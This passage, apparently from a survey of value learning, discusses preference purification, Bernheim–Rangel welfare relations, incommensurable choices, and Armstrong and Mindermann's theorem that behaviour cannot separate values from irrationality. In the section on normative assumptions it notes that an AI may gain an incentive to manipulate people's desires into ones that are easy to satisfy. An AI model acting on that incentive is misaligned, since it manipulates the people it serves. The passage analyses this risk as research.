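The number of rankings only roughly measures how good an explanation is. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows one simple rule, but an observer would need four rankings to account for their choices among sixteen wines. Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude, and note that the account of the diner is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each ranking applies. Dietrich and List's model makes this a requirement, because the observer must name the property of the context that changed the person's motivation.

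### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Even a good explanation of how context affects choices may not show what would be best for the person. Infante and colleagues discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, in which cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front and wants to make the customers better off by their own judgment. Sunstein and Thaler propose working out what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This is *preference purification*, the attempt to recover the preferences someone would have acted on if they had made no mistakes.

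Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no such preferences to recover. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display, and SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if those facts don't determine which is better for him overall, he can't work it out by reasoning. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he makes no error in reasoning by choosing it. His choices can therefore depend on the display too.

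If a rational person had to have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. Infante and colleagues argue that the director would learn nothing about Joe from this invented preference. They also think purification treats people as if each had an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained this agent's psychology.

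They apply the same criticism to a statistical version of purification, using the Allais paradox. In one situation, people choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble that gives a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, they choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many take the certain $500,000 in the first situation and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Let nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth 1 and $2.5 million be worth m. Someone who maximises expected utility would make these choices only if:

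1 > 0.1m + 0.89, so m < 1.1

0.1m > 0.11, so m > 1.1

No value of m satisfies both. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) proposed a way for professionals, such as a doctor treating an unconscious patient, to use inconsistent answers like these. The doctor fits a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then removes both distortions and decides by expected utility. Infante and colleagues ask where the patient's error is supposed to be. Someone facing the Allais gambles has just been told that the chance of getting nothing is 1%, and would say so if asked. They choose *as if* they had misjudged the probability, but that doesn't show they did. Infante and colleagues would accept the doctor's calculation as "regularisation", a way of making untidy data fit a useful model, provided nobody claims it reveals what the patient really prefers.

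Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, and argues that purification needs only the latter. If structural rationality means coherence among a person's attitudes, purification doesn't have to describe an inner agent. But this doesn't obviously answer the SuperReasoner argument, since Joe could become coherent either by always preferring cake or by always preferring fruit.

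Hausman also supports purifying preferences, at least as a way to measure welfare, and has disputed the criticism. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that Hausman doesn't fully endorse behavioural welfare economics, but maintain that his response also relies on an inner rational agent.

### Keeping only the comparisons that hold everywhere

Bernheim and Rangel avoid the question of what people really prefer. They separate the options in a choice from its *ancillary conditions*, features such as the wording or the default that may affect behaviour but that a planner regards as irrelevant. They then define a relation P\*:

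x P\* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition

Suppose someone values a mug at $3 when choosing and $7 when selling. In both cases, they take the mug over $2 and take $8 over the mug, so a planner can rank those options. But they take $5 over the mug when choosing and keep the mug when selling, so the planner can't rank the mug against $5. Bernheim and Rangel advise accepting this ambiguity.

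This relation can never contain a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose x P\* y, y P\* z and z P\* x. Offered all three, the person could not choose y (because x is available), z (because y is) or x (because z is). But they have to choose something, so there can be no such cycle. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other relation that never overrules the person's choices ranks fewer pairs.

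However, the relation may give the planner little guidance, and it treats sensible and foolish context-dependence alike. If the observer lists the options simply as "apple" and "nothing", then Sen's guest chooses each over the other on some menu, and the planner can't conclude that the guest would like an apple. How often this happens depends on how large context effects are. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, as a person's choices approach those of someone maximising a single utility function, the comparisons in P\* approach that function's ranking. For example, if a person values a mug at between $3 and $7 depending on the context, the planner can still conclude that they would rather buy it for $1 than go without.

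To get more guidance, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left. They know which side the traffic comes from and don't want to be hit, so stepping out isn't evidence of what they want. Infante and colleagues see discarding such choices as close to purification, since it removes choices that result from impaired reasoning. But Bernheim and Rangel don't assume that the remaining choices will agree, or that a complete ranking lies behind them, so the SuperReasoner argument is much less damaging to them than to Sunstein and Thaler. Thoma (2021) defends Bernheim and Rangel's framework, on the condition that economists rethink why measures of welfare should avoid paternalism.

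Sugden would rather give up measuring welfare by preferences. He thinks economists should value people's opportunities to choose, whether or not their choices are consistent. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he still holds that most of behavioural welfare economics depends on an inner rational agent. Valuing opportunity is a coherent position for someone designing a market, but it is less useful to an assistant that has to buy one lunch for Joe.

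### Options that people cannot rank

The SuperReasoner argument relies on the claim that even a fully informed person can't rank some options. Philosophers usually test for this by slightly improving one option. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of someone who has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier, but likes the pie better with whipped cream. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the pie with cream should be tastier than the sorbet, but the person may still find neither tastier. In that case, neither of the original desserts is tastier, and they aren't equally tasty either. As with Sen's maximal options, picking the pie doesn't show that the person thinks it is at least as good as the sorbet.

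Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls such options *incommensurable* and stresses that the difficulty need not come from ignorance. A minority of philosophers think it always does, and that one option is better in some way the person can't detect. Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise these cases. An agent that adds up weighted scores for cost and architecture will always rank Lisbon as better than, worse than, or equal to Barcelona. An agent that lists every option not beaten in all respects will list both cities, but it would also list both if the traveller were indifferent or clearly preferred one.

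People often have to choose between options they can't compare, which makes their preferences harder to infer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that they may then pick at random, and so reverse their choice when the same options come up again. An AI system that assumes a complete ranking would interpret this as limited rationality. The paper points out that companies create this situation when they train language models on human preferences, because annotators usually have to say which of two answers is better.

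Suppose the diner chooses at random between plain pie and sorbet, and between pie with cream and sorbet, but takes pie with cream over plain pie 95% of the time. Fitting a standard Boltzmann model with β = 1 to equal numbers of these three choices gives plain pie a value of 0, sorbet about 0.66 and pie with cream about 1.33. This puts sorbet between the two pies, although the diner has no such ranking. The model also predicts that the diner will choose pie with cream over plain pie only 79% of the time.

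An observer who sees all three comparisons could notice that the model fits badly. An observer who sees only the choices between plain pie and sorbet would find that the model fits perfectly, and couldn't tell whether the diner is indifferent, careless or unable to compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't choose. They simulated a person with two utility functions who could return both options when each was better on one of the functions. From 100 choices, their method recovered both functions, except for differences that don't affect the order of the options.

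The distinction affects how an assistant should behave. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot helping a fully rational person always has reason to let them make the final decision. If the person seems only partly rational, the robot will reliably let them decide only if it also tracks its uncertainty about what they want. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can therefore make a robot less likely to defer to them.

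Some people eventually settle such choices. Wang and Chang both think that deliberation can give someone a preference they didn't have before, even if they learn nothing new. A traveller who struggles to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona and then goes to Lisbon every summer may now have a stable preference, but an observer would be wrong to conclude that the traveller had it all along.

### Telling an error from a reason

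A context effect is most clearly an error when the choice can be judged by a standard that doesn't depend on the person's perceptions. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same energy on a more expensive tariff are making a mistake, because everyone can agree that paying less for the same thing is better. Evidence that someone misunderstood their options can also show that a context effect is an error. If a job seeker stops favouring job A after seeing a full list of local salaries, the decoy had probably misled them about the market.

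Neither kind of evidence helps with the mug or the Allais gambles, where people know what they are choosing between. The best evidence in these cases is how people respond when someone points out the effect. Leonard Savage, who developed the axioms of expected utility, at first made the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox himself. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, and saw that his choice in each situation mattered only if one of the same eleven tickets came up. Given one of those tickets, he would rather have $500,000 than a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, so he changed his second choice and said that he had corrected an error.

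Infante and colleagues are not convinced that Savage had found the uniquely correct answer. He used a third intuition to overrule one of the other two, and someone else might have started from a different description and revised the other choice. Bernheim and Rangel have a related worry about asking people which of their choices should count. A person's answer is another choice made in another context, and giving it special authority is a judgement that the choices themselves can't justify.

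These objections suggest a stricter test, in which people who started from different versions of a question all learn about the effect and then reconsider. If researchers did this with the mugs and the sellers kept their price at $7, explaining that they don't like parting with things they own, that would be evidence that they had a reason for asking more. If both groups agreed that ownership shouldn't matter and settled on about $4, it would be fair to say that the sellers had originally asked too much and the choosers had offered too little. But the groups might agree that ownership shouldn't matter and still settle on different prices, $6 for the sellers and $4 for the choosers. The difference would then be an error by their own standards, but an observer would still have no correct price to infer.

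## The argument that behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality

The students who priced the mugs may have had no settled values for an observer to find. But even stable values are hard to infer if the observer doesn't know how they lead to action. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that if the observer assumes nothing about this link, a person's behaviour is compatible with every possible set of values. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here, although it resolves many similar problems in science.

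### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

A *planner* p is a model of rationality that maps a reward function R to a policy p(R). A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer tries to find the compatible pair that describes the person.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer a generous starting point. The observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further watching can't reveal anything new. Even so, the following holds:

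For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. This planner ignores the person's values, but the result would still hold if planners had to respond to values. For example, a planner could return the best policy for every reward function except R, and return π for R. This planner is also compatible with π, and it describes someone who would be perfectly rational if they had any values other than R.

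Potential shaping and the other ambiguities of IRL arise even when the observer knows the planner. Watching the person in more environments removes some of them, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity between values and irrationality, because behaviour across many environments is just a larger policy and the same proof applies to it.

A Bayesian observer runs into the problem as a missing number. If the planner and the reward function are independent, the probability of a policy given a reward function is:

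P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), with the sum over all planners p

The observer can't calculate this without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Suppose an observer thinks the cake eater is equally likely to value cake or the diet more. People with good self-control do what they value more, and people with weak self-control eat the cake either way. If the observer believes that 10% of people have weak self-control, seeing the person eat cake every evening leaves a 9% chance that they value the diet more. If the observer believes that 90% do, the chance is 47%. Seeing the person eat cake on more evenings wouldn't change either figure.

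### Half of the worst possible regret

An assistant that can't determine someone's values may still have to act for them. Its *regret* is the value it loses by following its own policy σ instead of the best policy for the person's true reward function:

Reg(σ, R) = value of the best policy under R − value of σ under R

Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on this regret that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

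The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Choose the R with the largest gap between the value of the best policy, M, and the value of the worst, m. Suppose the assistant's policy earns g under R, so its regret is M − g. Under −R every value changes sign, so the best policy earns −m, the assistant earns −g, and its regret is g − m. Adding the two regrets gives:

(M − g) + (g − m) = M − m

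At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of M − m, the largest regret possible. The observer can't rule out either R or −R, because both are compatible with the person's behaviour.

Suppose the assistant orders either cake or fruit each evening, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If it always orders cake, its regret per evening is 0 if the person wants cake and 2 if they want fruit. If it alternates, its average regret is 1 in either case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, in which no policy can do better than alternating, which loses half of the attainable value under either reward function.

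The bound describes the worst case, and an assistant that hedges can at least avoid losing the full M − m. An assistant that picks one compatible reward function and maximises it loses that full amount if it picks −R for a person whose values are R.

### Three misreadings of the cake eater

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit a policy perfectly but nobody would accept as descriptions of a person. They use a *greedy* planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. They define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

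| Planner | Reward for eating the cake | Reward for skipping it | The cake eater, on this reading | Help this would justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Likes whatever they do | Ordering more cake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Dislikes whatever they do | Taking the cake away |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Has no preferences, and would eat the cake whatever they valued | None in particular |

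In the anti-greedy pair, the planner reverses a reward function that is already reversed, so the two reversals cancel and the person eats the cake.

Asking the cake eater what they want would not show which reading is right, because their answer is also behaviour. If they say they would rather stick to the diet, the greedy reading is that they like saying so, and the anti-greedy reading is that they hate saying so. In a short talk, Armstrong described the greedy reading as the theory that every decision of our lives is the best we could have made.

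Double negation can also be applied to sensible explanations. Suppose the cake eater values the diet but has weak self-control. The negated pair describes someone who wants the diet to fail but whose planner works against that goal. They buy vegetables and tell their friends about the diet because they are bad at getting what they want, and the evenings with cake are their occasional successes. An assistant that believed this would try to bring about more evenings with cake.

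### Why the simplest explanation does not help

These readings seem contrived, and one might hope that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, would rule out the degenerate pairs. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next because "add two" is simpler than the endless other formulas that fit those numbers.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of an object x in a programming language L is the length of the shortest program in L that outputs x. A string of a million sevens has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A string of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity, because a program that prints it must contain nearly all of the digits.

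Now take any compatible pair (p, R), however sensible. A program can turn it into the indifferent pair as follows:

1. Run the shortest program that outputs p and R.
2. Apply p to R, which gives the policy π.
3. Output a planner that ignores its input and returns π, together with a reward function that is always 0.

To get the greedy pair instead, the last step outputs the greedy planner and a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π would take. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs. These extra steps are the same for everyone, however complicated the person. If they add at most c bits to the program, then:

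K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest one. If the extra steps took 200 bits, the indifferent explanation would be at most 200 bits longer than the shortest explanation of the person, even if the shortest were a million bits long.

The negated pair (−p, −R) is close in complexity to (p, R) for a similar reason. Adding two minus signs makes the program at most c bits longer. Negating again restores (p, R), so the negated pair can't be more than c bits shorter.

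A few bits could still matter to a Bayesian, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit. An explanation that is 10 bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely. But the proof doesn't show which of (p, R) and (−p, −R) is shorter. The answer might depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding a maximum or a minimum, which is a poor reason to attribute one set of values to someone rather than the opposite set.

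The choice of language also matters because one could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair requires an enormous program. Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because the inventor of the language already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to *c-reasonable* languages, in which none of these constructions adds more than c bits. They leave how small c should be to intuition, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. The constructions take a few lines in ordinary programming languages.

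Their claims therefore have different standings:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Every reward function is compatible with every policy | Proved |
| Every policy risks at least half of the worst-case regret | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R) | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| The sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjectured |

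### Is the sensible explanation really complex?

The conjecture matters because the theorems don't rule out that the sensible pair is also among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann call a sensible pair "reasonable", meaning that it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They don't define the term formally because they think a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

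They first point out that such a pair has to specify a lot of detail. To describe a shopper whose valuations shift with arbitrary numbers, the pair must determine how far each number moves each valuation and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, not just that anchoring exists. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because the person never makes a mistake on the greedy and indifferent readings, and every action is equally bad on the anti-greedy reading.

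Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a policy doesn't contain the information needed to separate values from irrationality, because people who see the same behaviour judge it differently. A 1984 study found systematic differences between the explanations that Americans and Indians gave for the same actions. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition of someone's behaviour into values and irrationality would therefore reflect the judge's culture and personality, and even how the judge was asked. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for separating values from mistakes.

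These arguments make the conjecture plausible but do not prove it. Human behaviour is complex too, so a complex explanation of it may be the shortest one. Suppose the shortest program that predicts the cake eater represents a wish to diet and a weakness for cake. That program already contains most of the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs would have to reuse it. The conjecture requires the sensible pair to contain a lot of information beyond what the policy provides. Disagreement between cultures supports this, although some of the judges may be wrong. The long history of failure is weaker evidence, since a short program can be very hard to find.

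The version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) submitted to NeurIPS assumed that the extra information exceeded five times a certain constant. In the NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification and warned that the result would mean little if the constant was large. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. The later version presents the claim as a conjecture.

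The same reviewer thought the regret bound added little to the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, and advised emphasising simplicity more. Both points seem right. We would expect an observer who makes no assumptions to learn nothing, but Occam's razor is an assumption that usually works, so the argument that it fails here is more surprising.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. One could insist on a simple reward function or a simple planner, but the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that treats the cake eater as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at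 weekends. In a note introducing a forum version of the argument, Rohin Shah adds that machine learning researchers usually favour simple models by *regularisation*, which penalises complexity during training. Shah finds it suggestive that Kolmogorov complexity fails, but points out that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every such technique.

Physicists also have theories that no observation can tell apart. In the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines one in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory, because their predictions are identical. Two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour are more dangerous, because an AI system would act very differently depending on which set it maximised. A commenter gives the example of a person who drinks coffee and doesn't take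 heroin. An AI might infer that drinking coffee is a mistake and that the person would prefer not to. Or it might infer that avoiding heroin is the mistake, since the person would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

This difference also answers another NeurIPS reviewer's objection that regularised IRL still performs well even though it may not recover the true reward. Regularised IRL is good enough for copying the cake eater, which even the greedy pair does perfectly, but not for helping the cake eater.

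### People already read each other's values

The most common objection is that people infer each other's values from behaviour all the time. Armstrong presented the argument informally in a post called *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. When the post reappeared on another forum, a reader told Armstrong that people usually read each other's intentions correctly, and that relationships, markets and even going out for a walk depend on it. Another reader replied that this works mainly because people spend their time with others who resemble them.

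Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. This everyday success is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it is encouraging because it suggests that workable assumptions exist and that a human brain can hold them. It is harder to tell how well they work, since two friends who agree that the cake eater has weak self-control may both be right or may just be making the same assumption.

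A machine might be able to copy the assumptions people use to interpret each other. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, suggests that people do this largely through empathy, by projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto others. A system that could isolate this ability in the brain could use it to interpret everyone. But if the ability is mixed up with everything else the brain does, isolating it may require an understanding of what preferences and beliefs are, which the system lacked to begin with.

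### Would a few obvious constraints be enough?

The longest exchange with Armstrong began with a reader who thought the degenerate pairs were easy to rule out. That morning, the reader had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves instead. The anti-rational pair implies that they wanted to stab themselves, and the indifferent pair implies that they didn't mind either way. The reader thought this was reason enough to discard both.

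Strictly speaking, the sandwich doesn't rule out either reading, since both predict it. Readers rule both out because they already know that people don't generally want to stab themselves. This is an extra assumption, although an extremely safe one.

Armstrong replied that ruling out any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information. But a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one, and adding enough information to exclude them all would amount to writing out the person's values by hand. The reader answered that each example excludes a large class of reward functions, and asked why a system couldn't generalise from a reasonable number of examples, as machine learning systems normally do. This is a good question that the theorems do not resolve.

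The reader then proposed collecting examples of things people do and don't do. Each planner-reward pair would be scored by how well it predicts the examples and how much more reward it assigns to the things people do than to the things they don't. The reader would then subtract penalties for the complexity of the planner and the reward function, with the heavier penalty on the reward function.

This would exclude the anti-rational reading. But the greedy pair still has the maximum score for both prediction and reward, because its reward function rewards everything people do. The complexity penalty counts against copying a whole policy into the reward function, but it would not rule out a simple liking for sweet food. Unless somebody labels eating the cake as a mistake, the method will probably infer that the person who eats it wants it.

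Other suggestions in the comments have similar weaknesses:

- **Simple values, effective planning.** One reader proposed looking for a simple reward function that the person is good at pursuing, but noticed that this tends to pick out goals that are merely useful for other goals. By this test, someone saving for a house may seem to value a large bank balance. Another participant asked what would happen if human actions were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making the future worse than random actions would. A system that assumed people were effective would infer that they wanted this.
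- **Learning from experience.** A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* imagined a toddler who has to choose between a cupcake and a cricket. At first the toddler eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth attempt they reliably take the cupcake and smile. If people's choices improve with practice, the change shows which they prefer. That is convincing for the toddler, but the cake eater may eat more cake every month because a habit is getting stronger.

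Armstrong and the reader who gave the knife example eventually agreed that obvious constraints exclude many reward functions, but they still disagreed about whether a few such constraints would be enough to find a safe reward function. Armstrong did not want to abandon IRL and was looking for a way around the result.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, either of which could turn out to be right. In the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and a system generalises correctly from them. It can then learn from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, because it can identify which sentences describe what people want. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong thinks that anchoring, for example, is formally very close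 to an ordinary taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. The system would then treat a psychology paper as one more piece of human behaviour to predict, and would go wrong wherever nobody had supplied labels. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because the categories would still be unclear.

Both scenarios are consistent with the theorems, so which one holds is mostly an empirical question, and the answer may vary from one bias to another. Labels are likely to work for a person who misreads a price tag, since nearly everyone would call that a mistake. They are less likely to work for the students who wanted $7 for a mug, because people disagree about whether their reluctance to sell is a bias.

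### Evidence from inside the head

The theorem concerns behaviour, but an observer might also be able to study the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently.

Alice may call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and call because his manner suggests that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but she calls in both cases. An observer who could read the algorithm in Alice's head could tell them apart, because one version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and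 calls if it is below half.

This works only if the observer knows which part of the algorithm represents Alice's chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. The observer could also watch Alice play when she knows what Bob is holding, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that drawing conclusions from that already requires assuming a great deal about how people act on their desires.

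Even full knowledge of an agent's mechanism may not be enough to identify its values. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one of two buttons and switches to the other whenever an outsider presses a third button, X. That is the agent's entire algorithm. Pressing X might be like coercive brain surgery that stops the agent from doing what it wants, or like releasing it from annoying social obligations so that it can finally do what it wants. It might also change what the agent enjoys.

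Several readers thought the example proved little. One said a thermostat was more like a person than the agent was, and another asked what preferences a retractable pen has. They thought such things have no values to infer. Armstrong replied that many human values, like the agent's, shift with influences that people aren't sure are relevant.

The readers have a point about the toy agent. A human brain represents goals, compares possible outcomes and registers disappointment, and evidence of these processes could rule out the indifferent reading. This evidence would help less in choosing between sensible readings. Neuroscientists might find both a craving for cake and a resolution to diet in the cake eater's brain, but they would still have to decide which to call a value and which an obstacle.

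Appealing to evolution doesn't settle this either. One commenter suggested that whether something damages an agent depends on how it affects the agent's biological fitness. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the related idea that apparent irrationality may be an efficient use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. This could provide a prior over planners that isn't based on simplicity, but they think it would be extremely hard to apply and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. For example, a system that treated reproductive success as the true goal would have to count contraception as a mistake.

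### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation can't supply. Examples are "people are at least weakly rational" and "the effect of this arbitrary number on this price is a bias". The Boltzmann model includes a very strong normative assumption, that every departure from the best action is random noise.

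Suppose a person says when calm that they want to keep to a diet, but eats cake when tempted. An observer who assumes that calm statements are better evidence of values than tempted actions will conclude that the person values the diet, while one who assumes that actions are better evidence than words will conclude that they value the cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison fits the logic well, since both inferences need an extra premise, but it fits the subject less well. Whether the cake eater would regret the cake tomorrow is a psychological fact, even if their behaviour so far doesn't reveal it. Hume's argument applies at the next step, when the observer decides that regret, rather than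 craving, shows what the person values.

How we separate values from irrationality also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advert changes what someone buys. They may have acquired a new desire and be acting on it rationally, or the advert may have overridden the desires they still have. Both explanations fit the purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI system that assigns even a small probability to the first explanation may have an incentive to change people's behaviour, because it can choose new desires that are very easy to satisfy.

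Later researchers generally accept the central result. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats that methods based only on behaviour inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as one reason why human values are hard to specify, and considers what happens when designers use a simplified encoding of them.

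Armstrong and Mindermann call the result "no reason for despair". They see a large space between assuming noisy rationality, which is too strong because people make systematic mistakes, and assuming only simplicity, which is too weak. They hope that a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward function would allow an observer to infer the rest from enough data.

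## Modelling or learning human biases

Psychologists have catalogued many ways in which people fail to make the best choice, and their findings are an obvious source for the modest assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann hoped for. Researchers can write known biases into the rationality model or have a machine learning system learn them from data. Either approach would replace the assumption that people choose optimally apart from random noise.

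### When noise is the wrong explanation

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, don't average out over many observations. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. The observer knows that the effort has a utility of −1 and wants to infer the utility of finishing. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never, because finishing early is slightly better. After six days of waiting, an observer who assumes noisy optimality is therefore very confident that the utility of finishing is below 1. When the person finishes after all, the estimate returns to about where it started, because the observer can explain the nine days only as very noisy behaviour.

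A better explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd. Suppose k = 1 and finishing brings a reward of 2.5 on the day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3, or about 0.33, so the person waits. They make the same comparison every day until the last. On that day the alternative to working is worth 0, so they start. Anyone who values the reward between two and three times the effort will behave like this. In the simulation, an observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that the person didn't care about the work.

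Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of a person's rationality harms reward inference. They simulated biased people by changing one part of the formula for the value of an action. For example, a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead is myopic, and one who inflates the probability of good outcomes is optimistic. An observer watched the behaviour and updated a prior over possible reward functions. The researchers had chosen the true rewards, so they could check how much probability the observer assigned to those rewards after updating.

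An observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In one maze, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The Boltzmann observer becomes wrongly confident that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

With the correct model, the biases themselves did little damage, and some of them helped. In small random problems, Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tested, except a distorted perception of gains and losses, made a person easier to learn from than a rational person at at least one strength of the bias. In their driving example, a driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four of the reward functions tested, so an observer learns almost nothing about how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans only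 three steps ahead merges if they value speed a little, but goes off the road to overtake if they value it a lot. Watching this driver removes about half of the observer's uncertainty about which of the four reward functions is correct.

The observer has to know about the bias to benefit from it, but approximate knowledge often helped. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting. This is the best reason to think that even an imperfect model of human biases would improve on that assumption. However, each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have a mixture, including some that nobody has described yet.

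Behaviour can also show that the standard model fits badly. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan around only the objects they notice. A driver who tended to overlook ice drove over two icy patches about equally often. The researchers then fitted a standard IRL model to this behaviour. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. The fitted driver was noisier, sometimes missed the destination, and largely avoided one of the patches. A less restricted reward function might have fitted better, but only by misrepresenting the driver's failure to notice ice as a liking for it.

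### Inferring temptation and false beliefs together

Evans and colleagues built a model that can explain an action by a preference, a false belief, a temptation or noise, and infers all of them together. It describes a person by the value they place on each outcome, their beliefs about the world, how steeply they discount future rewards, how noisy their choices are, and whether they foresee their own temptations. A *naive* person expects to want later what they want now, while a *sophisticated* person knows they will be tempted and plans around it. Inference then works as in Bayesian IRL, but with a prior over combinations of these traits and not just over reward functions.

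One of their cases involves two people, Alice and Beth, looking for lunch in a small town. The town has a vegetarian café and two identical donut shops, one of them on the direct route to the café. Alice takes this route and goes into the donut shop. If she had only wanted a donut, she would have gone to the other shop, which is nearer to where she started, and if she had only wanted to go to the café, she would have walked on.

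To see how a naive planner ends up there, suppose that the café is worth 10, a donut is worth 4, and k = 1. From the start, the options look like this:

| Destination | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
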